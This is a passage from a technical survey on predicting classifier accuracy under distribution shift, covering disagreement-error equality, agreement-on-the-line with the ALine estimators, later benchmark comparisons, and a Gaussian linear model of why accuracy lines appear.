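1. On any input, the chance that a random run is wrong is one minus the share of votes for the true class. Grouping inputs by that share gives error = Σ_q (1 − q) C(q).
2. Two runs disagree when the first chooses some class k and the second chooses anything else, which has probability Σ_k q_k(1 − q_k). Grouping in the same way gives disagreement = Σ_q (1 − q) q N(q).
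3. Calibration allows us to replace C(q) with q N(q) in the first expression, which turns it into the second.

When calibration is imperfect, subtracting the second expression from the first gives

error − disagreement = Σ_q (1 − q) [C(q) − q N(q)].

Jiang and colleagues define the *class-aggregated calibration error* as the sum of the absolute values of the terms in square brackets. Since 1 − q is never more than 1, the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed this calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the calibration error was 0.044 for networks that differed in data and initial weights and 0.101 for those that differed only in data order. The actual gaps were 0.012 and 0.033. The bound was larger where the gap was larger, but it was at least three times the actual gap in both cases.

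The equality can also hold without calibration, because it requires only that the terms in the last formula sum to zero. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two classes. On half the inputs 10% of runs choose class 0, and on the other half 20% do. Disagreement is 18% on the first half and 32% on the second, which averages 25%. If class 0 is right 25% of the time on the first half and never on the second, the error rates are 30% and 20%, which also average 25%. The ensemble is nevertheless miscalibrated on both halves.

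The theorem applies to any classifier, any source of randomness and any test data, provided that the ensemble is calibrated on that test data. It does not explain why ensembles of neural networks should be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues reject the explanation that two runs with differently ordered data see different examples at first and so behave like runs on separate datasets. Their reason is that runs that differ only in their initial weights behave in much the same way. A more promising hypothesis, which they take from earlier theoretical work, is that different initial weights lead networks to rely on different predictive features of the same photographs.

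### The same equality as bias and variance

Statisticians divide a model's squared error into two parts: the squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average prediction and the truth, and the variance, which is the spread of predictions around their average. Suppose we write each run's answer as a list with a 1 for the class it chose and a 0 for every other class, and write the true label in the same way. A wrong answer is then always at a squared distance of 2 from the truth, so, averaged over runs,

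2 × error = squared bias + variance.

The variance of these lists is Σ_k q_k(1 − q_k), which is the chance that two runs disagree. Error therefore equals disagreement exactly when the squared bias equals the variance. On the photographs that split the runs 80 to 20, the variance is always 0.32, while the squared bias is 0.08 when the majority is right and 1.28 when it is wrong. If the runs are calibrated, the majority is right on four of every five such photographs, and the squared bias averages 0.32.

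Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, extend this result to networks that output probabilities. If the ensemble is calibrated, squared bias is on average at least as large as variance, and the two become equal as the networks become certain of their answers. They also measured both quantities on individual photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For correctly classified photographs, variance rose almost in proportion to squared bias, and lines fitted on logarithmic axes had an R² between 0.977 and 0.996. For misclassified photographs, squared bias was larger than variance, so the networks' outputs were closer to one another than to the correct answer.

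The pattern appeared in large networks and weakened in small ones. It was absent in an 8-layer network with a single filter in its first stage. Chen and colleagues link the pattern to networks having enough capacity to fit any training data, which is consistent with Nakkiran and Bansal's restriction to classifiers that fit their training data perfectly.

### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

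Since the theorem permits any test data, Jiang and colleagues also tried distribution shifts. They used PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained five pairs of ResNet50 networks on each style and tested them on all four. The networks in a pair shared their training images but differed in initial weights, data order and augmentation. Some pairs started from scratch, and others started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, with only the last layer initialized differently.

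| Training → test | Pretrained: error | Pretrained: disagreement | From scratch: error | From scratch: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons → art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 69.1% | 41.9% |
| Cartoons → photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 40.7% |
| Art → sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% | 65.2% | 55.1% |
| Photographs → art | 33.2% | 26.5% | 69.0% | 43.0% |
| Photographs → cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 72.9% | 44.3% |
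| Photographs → sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 78.2% | 23.9% |

For pretrained networks, Jiang and colleagues count the equality as roughly satisfied on all but three of the twelve shifts. The exceptions are photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs (52.0% error and 29.1% disagreement). This count is generous, since it accepts sketches to art despite a gap of 10 points. Disagreement is lower than error on eleven of the twelve shifts, so using it to estimate error would usually be too optimistic.

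Networks sometimes agree much more often than they are right, which shows that they share mistakes. Two pretrained networks that learned from photographs agree on 79% of cartoons, but each is right on only about 33%. Both can be right on at most about 33% of the cartoons, so they must give the same wrong label on at least about 46%.

Pretraining can bring disagreement closer to the error rate or move it further away. In four of the six rows, pretrained networks come much closer to equality than networks trained from scratch, even though sharing pretrained weights might be expected to make them agree too often. On cartoons, however, pretraining cuts disagreement between networks trained on photographs from 44% to 21%, while their error rate falls only from 73% to 67%. Shared starting weights may well account for much of the agreement in that case. They can't account for it on sketches, where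 networks trained on photographs from scratch agree 76% of the time while being wrong 78% of the time. Those networks still share an architecture and a training set, and disagreement varied widely between pairs.

### The objection that calibration needs labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem is of little practical help. To know that disagreement equals error on a new dataset, one must first check that the ensemble is calibrated there. That check requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added it as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

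An ensemble that is calibrated on familiar data can be less well calibrated elsewhere, so the check is still necessary. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ranked test photographs by how much the networks disagreed about them, then measured calibration error as they added photographs in order from least to most disagreement. The error rose steadily on CIFAR-10 itself and was higher overall under the shift to CINIC-10. Results on ImageNet and PACS were similar. The bound on the gap is therefore loosest where disagreement is high, which is where a reliable estimate of error would be most useful.

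Kirsch and Gal also give a much shorter proof that makes the equality less mysterious. Disagreement is the error rate one would predict if true labels occurred in the same proportions as the ensemble's votes. The equality then means that predicted and actual error match on average. Calibration at every q is a stronger assumption that implies this. A single calibrated network would also satisfy the equality if it drew its answers at random from its output probabilities.

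The equality is less fragile than the calibration that Jiang and colleagues use to derive it. Kirsch and Gal found that, as they added photographs with more disagreement, the gap between error and disagreement leveled off even though calibration error kept growing. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. They consider this regularity intriguing and unexplained by the calibration measures. It may be partly because calibration error sums absolute values, whereas positive and negative terms can cancel in the gap. A linear relation with an offset would also be enough for methods such as agreement-on-the-line, which need a predictable relation between agreement and accuracy but not equality.

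That defense works only where the errors cancel, and nothing in the unlabeled data guarantees that they do. In the PACS results, pretrained networks that went from photographs to cartoons disagreed on 21% of images and had an error rate of 67%. When they went from cartoons to art, they disagreed on 25% and had an error rate of 26%. Judged by disagreement alone, the first shift looks slightly easier, although its error rate was more than twice as high. Ensembles have a good record of calibration on familiar data, but on shifted data the equality of disagreement and error is a hypothesis that needs testing with at least some labels.

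### How much the shared data fixes

Where the equality holds, the share of inputs whose answers the training data don't determine is about the same as the networks' error rate. In the experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, reordering the training data changed the answer on 30% of test photographs, while the error rate stayed near 34%.

When two networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, many of their mistakes fall on the same inputs. Suppose each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs and they disagree on 100. If there are only two labels, each is wrong alone on 50 inputs, and both are wrong on another 50. Independent mistakes would coincide on only about 10. With more than two labels, both networks are wrong on at least 50 inputs, but they give the same wrong label on at most 50. They therefore share far more errors than chance would produce, but give far fewer identical wrong answers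 than they would if the data and training procedure together determined every answer.

Two networks trained on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 training photographs agreed on about 65% of test photographs, and two trained on the same photographs agreed on about 70%. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on the particular training examples. It could come from the similarity between the two halves, which were drawn from the same source, or from the shared architecture and training procedure. The amount of data does matter, since Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement falls along with error as the training set grows.

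Label disagreement can also exaggerate how much the training data leave undetermined. As Kirsch and Gal point out, it measures total uncertainty, which combines uncertainty about the right model with ambiguity in the input itself. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that it could equally well show a cat or a dog. Every run might give each label a probability very close to 50%, with tiny differences between seeds deciding which is higher. The runs would disagree about the label half the time, even though training had fixed their probabilities almost completely. Such ambiguity can explain only a small part of the 30% disagreement on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the full dataset label about 95% of the same test photographs correctly, so few of them can be that ambiguous.

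## Agreement-on-the-line and accuracy estimates without labels

Agreement can help estimate accuracy on shifted data even when the two aren't equal, as long as the shift changes both in the same way, because we can measure agreement without labels. Baek and colleagues found that this condition often holds for neural networks. They studied more than 20 shifts and give detailed results for eight. They used about 50 ImageNet networks for one of the eight and at least 150 networks for each of the others. Most of the networks came from a collection that Miller and colleagues had built. On probit axes, they plotted each network's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the original data, and did the same for each pair's agreement rate.

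### Three properties of the two lines

The pattern that they call agreement-on-the-line consists of three properties:

1. When the accuracies lie close to a line (R² of at least 0.95), the agreement rates do too.
2. When both fit a line well, the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept.
3. When the accuracies fit a line poorly (R² of at most 0.75), the agreement rates do too.

| OOD test | Accuracy slope | Accuracy intercept | Accuracy R² | Agreement slope | Agreement intercept | Agreement R² |
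|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
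| Camelyon17-WILDS, tissue slides | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, wild animals | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |

The first six shifts illustrate the first two properties, and the last two illustrate the third. On Camelyon17 the slopes nearly match, but each line explains only about a quarter of the variation, so neither line reveals much about any one network. On iWildCam even the slopes differ. The R² thresholds only define "strong" and "weak" for these eight shifts. Across all the shifts, the two lines are closer together where the fit is better.

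Someone without OOD labels can observe only the agreement line, so the third property matters most in practice. It implies that if the agreement rates fit a line well, the accuracies fit one at least moderately well. Only two of the eight shifts above test this, though results on other shifts support it.

The evidence that the slopes match is weaker than it first appears. The researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of ten networks per shift and computed the difference between the two slopes in each subset. The middle 95% of these differences included zero on all six strong shifts except CIFAR-10.2. But on ImageNet-V2 the range was −0.072 to 0.061, so the mismatch there could be as large as the one on CIFAR-10.2. The test also did not cover the intercepts.

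On all six strong shifts, the agreement line is slightly higher than the accuracy line for ID rates above about 62%. Agreement therefore falls less than accuracy does, as it would if the shift caused the networks to make some of the same mistakes.

The pattern also appeared in a language task. The researchers compared 99 question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on questions about Amazon product reviews. Because the answers are phrases, the researchers measured agreement between two models by word overlap, scoring each model's answer as if the other's were correct. The agreement scores fitted a line with an R² of 0.94.

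### Why the match needs its own explanation

The agreement line does not follow from the accuracy line. Suppose two networks lie exactly on the CIFAR-10.1 accuracy line, with ID accuracies of 95% and 90% and OOD accuracies of about 88% and 81%. Suppose also that the better network is right wherever the other is right, and that they give the same wrong label whenever both are wrong. They then agree on 95% of ID photographs and about 93% of OOD photographs. But the accuracy line maps an ID rate of 95% to an OOD rate of about 88%, so this pair's agreement would be almost five points above the line.

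Other kinds of classifier show that this can happen in practice. Baek and colleagues tested logistic regression, kernel machines, nearest-neighbor classifiers, random forests and several other methods on foggy CIFAR-10 photographs, and the accuracies of these methods again lay on the neural networks' line. On several shifts, agreement rates between pairs within some of these families also fell on a line, but usually with a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. Random features, a method that trains a simple classifier on fixed features, was an exception on CIFAR-10.2, where its agreement line had a slope close to that of the accuracy line.

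The match also doesn't follow from the equality of disagreement and error, which concerns runs of one training procedure. If that equality held on both test sets, agreement would equal accuracy on each, and the two lines would coincide. But pairs of models with different architectures also lie on the agreement line, as do pairs of checkpoints from a single run, and for most of these pairs agreement doesn't equal average accuracy on either test set.

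The two lines imply something weaker than equality. Let a be their common slope, and define a pair's gap as the average probit of its two accuracies minus the probit of its agreement. Subtracting the agreement line from the accuracy line cancels the intercept:

OOD gap = a × ID gap.

The OOD gap is the ID gap multiplied by a, so if the equality holds on ID data, it also holds on OOD data. In a plot of both gaps for 468 random pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, most gaps were not zero, but they followed the predicted line.

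High accuracy cannot explain the match either, because pairs of poor networks also lie on the line. One might expect agreement between very good networks to behave like accuracy, since any network's agreement with a perfect classifier equals its accuracy, but this reasoning does not extend to poor networks.

Pairs of neural networks with different architectures follow the line, so the pattern doesn't require a shared architecture. The other classifiers learned from the same training data but mostly had different agreement lines, so the data alone don't determine the line. Something neural networks have in common must contribute. Baek and colleagues concluded that the matching slopes are specific to neural networks, though later work proved that linear classifiers can also produce them.

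### ALine-S and ALine-D

The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, uses a set of networks, a labeled ID test set and an unlabeled OOD test set:

1. Measure each network's ID accuracy.
2. Measure the ID and OOD agreement of every pair of networks.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line by least squares, which gives a slope â and an intercept b̂.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimates are unreliable.
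5. Estimate each network's OOD accuracy as Φ(â · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b̂).

The fourth step also helps when choosing between networks. If agreement lies on a line, accuracy probably does too, so the network with the highest ID accuracy is a sensible choice for the shifted data.

On CIFAR-10.2, a small mismatch between the lines produces a noticeable error. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, which is 1.645 on the probit scale, the two fits give:

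- accuracy line: 0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287 = 0.976, or about 83.5%;
- agreement line: 0.839 × 1.645 − 0.226 = 1.154, or about 87.6%.

ALine-S can use only the second line, so it overestimates this network's accuracy by about four points. The same calculation for CIFAR-10.1 overestimates accuracy by only 0.7 points. The agreement points fit their line almost perfectly on both shifts, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.997, so the check in step 4 would not have revealed which estimate was worse.

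ALine-S gives two networks with the same ID accuracy the same estimate, even if one of them agrees with the others unusually often on the OOD data. ALine-D, the second method, uses this extra information. It assumes that accuracy and agreement share a line, and it replaces the intercept with the value implied by each pair's own agreement. For networks h and h′, this gives

½[u(h) + u(h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + â · (average ID accuracy, in probits − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)),

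where u(h) is the probit of the unknown OOD accuracy of h. We can compute everything on the right without OOD labels. Each pair contributes one equation, so n networks give n(n − 1)/2 equations for n unknowns. ALine-D finds the values of u that fit them best by least squares and converts these back to percentages.

The method needs at least three networks. Two networks give only one equation, which fixes the sum of u(h) and u(h′) but not either value. They also give only one point on the agreement plot, which isn't enough to fit a line. Three networks give three equations. If the right-hand sides are d₁₂, d₁₃ and d₂₃, then u₁ = d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃ for the first network, and the other two follow the same pattern. For example, if the three values are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the networks' probits are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, which correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 84% and 79%.

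For larger sets, solving the least-squares problem shows how the two methods differ. Let rᵢⱼ be the height of the pair (i, j) above the fitted agreement line. On the probit scale, ALine-D's estimate for network i equals ALine-S's estimate plus

2/(n − 2) · Σⱼ rᵢⱼ.

This correction is roughly twice the average height of the network's pairs above the line, so ALine-D raises its estimate for a network that agrees with the others more than expected and lowers it for one that agrees less. This makes sense if agreement is a sign of accuracy, but ALine-D also raises its estimate when the extra agreement comes from shared mistakes.

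The residuals of a least-squares line sum to zero, so the corrections do too. ALine-D can therefore change the networks' accuracy estimates relative to one another, but it can't correct an error in the line that affects them all.

### Errors in the 2022 comparison

Baek and colleagues compared the two methods with four others. Three of these use a network's confidence, the highest probability that it gives to any label:

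- *Average confidence* takes the mean confidence on OOD inputs as the estimated accuracy.
- *Difference of confidences* (DoC) subtracts the drop in mean confidence, from ID to OOD inputs, from the ID accuracy.
- *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) finds the threshold at which the share of ID inputs below it equals the ID error rate. The share of OOD inputs above the threshold is the estimated accuracy. In this comparison, ATC used the entropy of all the probabilities in place of confidence.

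The fourth method uses a pair's OOD agreement as its accuracy estimate, which in effect assumes that disagreement equals error. The table gives each method's average absolute error in percentage points.

| OOD test | Raw agreement | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 5.98 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5.42 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 4.35 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
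| ImageNet-V2 | 6.70 | 66.2 | 11.50 | 1.14 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 3.47 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 2.57 | 5.94 | 5.49 | 1.31 | 1.97 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered color saturation | 4.14 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 8.99 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| RxRx1-WILDS, cell images | 8.69 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.97 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
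| Camelyon17-WILDS | 6.79 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 11.93 | 8.31 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 7.35 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 12.12 | 6.01 | 4.95 |

ALine-D has the lowest error on seven of the ten shifts, sharing first place with ALine-S on CIFAR-10.2. Its lead over ATC is often small, and ATC is clearly better on ImageNet-V2. The researchers state that the error is at most 2 points wherever agreement is on the line, but their own table contradicts this for CIFAR-10.2 and, narrowly, for ImageNet-V2. They also state that ALine-D beats its rivals where accuracy is not on the line. That is true on Camelyon17, but average confidence does better on iWildCam. (The error of 66.2 for average confidence on ImageNet-V2 looks like a mistake. With networks that are mostly well over 50% accurate, an error that large would require a mean confidence close to zero.)

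ALine-S and ALine-D have the same error on CIFAR-10.2. This fits the algebra above, because the agreement line is too high for all the networks and ALine-D can't lower all their accuracy estimates. On Camelyon17, where networks with equal ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracies, ALine-D's corrections reduce the error from 8.3 points to 5.5. ALine's main advantage over ATC is with weak networks, for which ATC's estimates are generally poor.

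Sets of fewer than 15 networks, rather than hundreds, were enough for good estimates on CIFAR-10.1, foggy CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-V2. Checkpoints from a single training run can also serve as the set, though the estimates were less accurate. With checkpoints, ALine-D had an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 for separately trained networks.

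Mixing architectures doesn't always improve the estimates. Twenty networks of varied architectures gave better estimates than twenty of one architecture on CIFAR-10.1 and foggy CIFAR-10. But on the satellite images, ten networks of one architecture did better than ten of varied architectures.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since extended the method to fine-tuned foundation models and to networks that adapt to their test inputs. Others have proposed alternatives, most of which need only one network. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering ten methods, 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets (27 image and two text).

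Yu and colleagues measure how well each method ranks models, not how close its estimates are to the true accuracies. They use Spearman's rank correlation between a method's scores for a set of models and the models' true OOD accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They count a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

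By that standard, the method they call "agreement" is effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, the most of any method. ATC follows with 19. COTT, which measures how far a model's predictions on OOD data depart from the label frequencies in ID data, has 18. Neighborhood invariance, which checks whether a model keeps its answer when the input is slightly altered, has 15 of the 27 image datasets. The other six methods do much worse. Some of the results are:

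| OOD test | What changes | Agreement | ATC | COTT | Neighborhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.990 | 0.818 |
| RxRx1 | laboratory batch | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.979 | −0.538 |
| ImageNet-R | artistic style | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.885 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | rebuilt test set | 0.807 | 0.780 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
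| iWildCam | camera location | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.618 | 0.540 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that an earlier model got wrong | 0.197 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 0.818 |
| CelebA | only blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 | −0.825 | 0.027 |
| CheXpert | one group of chest X-ray patients | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.853 | −0.786 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.668 | −0.513 |

On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, agreement's scores are negative, so choosing the model it ranks highest would be worse than choosing at random. ATC's failures are less severe, which gives it a slightly higher average score over all 29 datasets (0.68 versus 0.67).

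Most methods work well on artificial corruptions, the shifts that earlier studies relied on most, and less well on natural ones. They do worst on CelebA, CheXpert and Waterbirds, where the test set is a subgroup on which models make errors because of a spurious feature. In CelebA's training photographs, most of the blond people are women, and models confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues checked whether testing on a subgroup was itself the problem by testing each class separately in PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Agreement still scored between 0.68 and 0.92, which suggests that the spurious feature is the cause.

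Agreement can rank models well even where calibration fails. Yu and colleagues measured class-aggregated calibration error, which limits the gap between disagreement and error, on two shifted datasets, ImageNet-R and RxRx1. It was much higher on both than on familiar ImageNet data, and much higher on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R. Yet agreement ranked models better on RxRx1 (0.979) than on ImageNet-R (0.926). These are only two datasets, but the result makes sense, because agreement could overstate every model's accuracy by a similar amount and still rank the models correctly.

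It is unclear how much of this success is due to agreement. Yu and colleagues describe the method as using agreement-on-the-line, but elsewhere they attribute its success to the equality of disagreement and error, so it isn't clear which estimator they ran. The choice matters because, when the slope is positive, ALine-S's estimate always rises with ID accuracy. ALine-S therefore ranks models in the same order as ID accuracy does, and agreement adds nothing to the ranking. ALine-D can change the order, but only through its corrections. The ten methods don't include ranking by ID accuracy alone, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much agreement improves on that ranking.

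Three other comparisons omit ALine from their main results. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compare twelve scores that need only one model's output probabilities. They favor the nuclear norm, which is high when a model is confident about individual inputs and spreads its answers over many classes. In *ODP-Bench*, however, the nuclear norm is effective on only seven of the 29 datasets and scores 0.26 on ImageNet-V2.

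In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) train an estimator on a model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The estimator learns from labeled ID data which regions of logit space contain correct answers. One version's accuracy estimates are off by an average of 0.61 points on CIFAR-10.2, compared with 4.59 for ATC, but by 2.83 on CIFAR-10.1. The other version's estimates are off by 4.19 points on CIFAR-10.2 and 1.22 on CIFAR-10.1, so someone without OOD labels would not know which version to use.

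*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the most recent of the three, addresses shared mistakes directly. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that a model's own outputs are a poor guide under a shift, since the shift may bias them all in the same way. Their method, FRAP, adds a second model with much broader training, such as CLIP. It rescales the second model's probabilities to match those of the model under test, averages the two with more weight on whichever is more confident, and scores how well the tested model matches the average. As in ATC, a threshold set on labeled ID data turns these scores into an error estimate.

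Average errors over 18 test sets were:

| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| COTT | 6.72 |
| FRAP with random outputs in place of CLIP | 8.10 |
| ATC, two versions | 8.45 and 8.48 |
| CLIP's labels treated as the truth | 10.32 |
| Raw disagreement | 14.87 |

Raw disagreement did worst of the methods tested, so treating it as the error rate is a poor way to estimate accuracy under these shifts. Li and colleagues interpret the result with random outputs as a sign that FRAP is robust. That result also shows that the information from CLIP accounts for only about 1.6 points of the improvement. Even with random outputs, FRAP did slightly better than ATC, so most of its advantage over raw disagreement must come from the threshold and the tested model's confidence.

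None of these newer comparisons tests ALine's percentage estimates against the newer methods, so the 2022 results remain the best direct evidence of ALine's accuracy. The 2025 benchmark gives a better idea of how often agreement fails.

### The limits of unlabeled data

No method can estimate OOD accuracy on every shift from unlabeled data alone, a point for which Baek and colleagues cite *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* by Garg and others (2022). In the earlier example, cows always stand on grass in the training photographs, so a shape rule and a grass rule both fit the labels. Suppose the two rules give different answers on half of the OOD photographs, and a network has learned the grass rule. Its OOD accuracy is 50% if the shape rule is correct and 100% if the grass rule is correct.

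An estimator that uses only ID labels and unlabeled OOD photographs has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. The data doesn't include people's knowledge that cows are not defined by grass.

Comparing more networks doesn't help. Agreement doesn't depend on labels, so the agreement plot and its R² are identical in the two cases. When ALine users check that agreement lies on a line, they rely on a regularity that Baek and colleagues observed on many benchmarks. The check can reveal some shifts on which the method fails, but it can't prove that accuracy follows the same line.

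A theorem in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) shows that the problem can persist without distribution shift. In the theorem's setting, the person who trains the model and the person who evaluates it have the same labeled examples, and both know that the correct labels follow some rule from a given class. The evaluator can also run the model on new unlabeled inputs. If the labeled examples leave more than one rule possible, the error of the evaluator's estimate can't shrink to zero, no matter how many unlabeled inputs the evaluator uses.

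The proof again compares cases that look the same to the evaluator. Suppose the trainer picks at random one of the rules that fit the labeled examples and uses it as the model. The model makes no mistakes if that rule is the correct one, and some mistakes otherwise. The evaluator sees the same labeled examples and model outputs in both cases.

Ruling out all but the correct rule typically takes at least as many labeled examples as the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each input is a string of d bits and each rule tests whether a particular subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. The VC dimension is then d, and the evaluator needs about d labeled examples. A class as flexible as large neural networks would require far more.

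Estimating accuracy is much easier when the evaluator has labeled examples that the trainer has not seen. Talwar notes the standard result that a number of such examples proportional to 1/α² is enough to estimate accuracy to within α. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the model or the correct rule is. The examples must come from the source on which the evaluator wants to know the accuracy. ALine's labeled test set meets these conditions for ID accuracy but contains no OOD examples.

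For the shifts in the 2022 comparison, matching ALine-D would not take many OOD labels. If a network's true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is about 88%, counting its correct answers on about 550 randomly chosen photographs would estimate that accuracy with an average error of 1.1 points, the same as ALine-D's. On CIFAR-10.2, where the two lines differ more, about 60 labeled photographs would be enough to match ALine-D if the network's true accuracy is about 84%.

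## A Gaussian model of when the two lines appear

The skill-and-difficulty model from 2019 produces an accuracy line because it describes each classifier by a single number. A second model starts from the data and derives the line from geometry. Miller and colleagues proposed this model for accuracy, and *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) extended it to agreement. It has only two classes and linear classifiers, which makes it far simpler than a deep network trained on photographs and lets us calculate both lines and see exactly when they match.

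### One line for every linear classifier

Each input x is a list of d numbers with a label y that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input equals yμ plus noise, where μ is a fixed vector and the noise is normal with variance σ² in every direction. The inputs form two round clouds, centered at μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the label from the sign of θ · x, the weighted sum of the input's entries.

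The classifier is right when y(θ · x) is positive. This quantity is normal with mean θ · μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. It follows that

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Suppose that the shift multiplies the class means by α and the standard deviation of the noise by γ. The same calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = αθ · μ / (γσ‖θ‖) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

The weights affect OOD accuracy only through ID accuracy, so every linear classifier lies on one line of slope α/γ, however it was trained. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the clouds move closer together, and a classifier with 95% ID accuracy drops from 1.645 to 1.15 on the probit scale, or about 87.5% OOD accuracy. The noise can be stronger in some directions than others, as long as the shift scales it by the same factor in all of them.

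This line has no intercept, because a classifier that guesses between two classes is right half the time on both sources. The lines fitted to CIFAR-10 networks in 2022 have intercepts, but those for CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, fog and snow also pass almost exactly through the point for guessing. A guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time, and at an ID accuracy of 10% these four lines give OOD accuracies between 9.7% and 10.3%. The two-class derivation doesn't cover the ten-class case.

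### Shifts in a random direction

A shift may also move the class means sideways. Miller and colleagues let the new mean be αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. This adds a term to the OOD accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ/‖θ‖) · Δ.

The product of θ/‖θ‖ and Δ is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/√d. Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues makes this precise. If θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

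|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

For β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and a probability of 95%, the bound gives:

| Dimensions d | Largest distance from the line, in probits | OOD accuracy when the line gives 84.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 80.6% to 87.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 84.0% to 84.2% |

To cover N classifiers at once, we replace 2/δ with 2N/δ. For 1,000 classifiers, the two bounds rise only to 0.230 and 0.0073.

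The bound depends on σ√d, roughly the length of the noise vector, so many dimensions don't help if the noise in each is tiny. Miller and colleagues simulated the model with 100,000 dimensions but set σ to about 0.032, which brings the bound back to 0.136. Their logistic and ridge regression classifiers closely followed the predicted line of slope 0.7, and so did nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests, although the theorem doesn't apply to those two.

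### What breaks the accuracy line

The theorem requires the shift direction to be unrelated to the classifiers. An adversary who knows a classifier's weights can break this condition by moving the class means directly against them. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues set Δ to −0.03 times the unit vector along one classifier's weights. With their other settings, this lowers that classifier's probit accuracy by 0.47, enough to reduce an accuracy of 84% to 70%. A random shift more than thirty times as long would rarely change the probit accuracy by more than 0.14.

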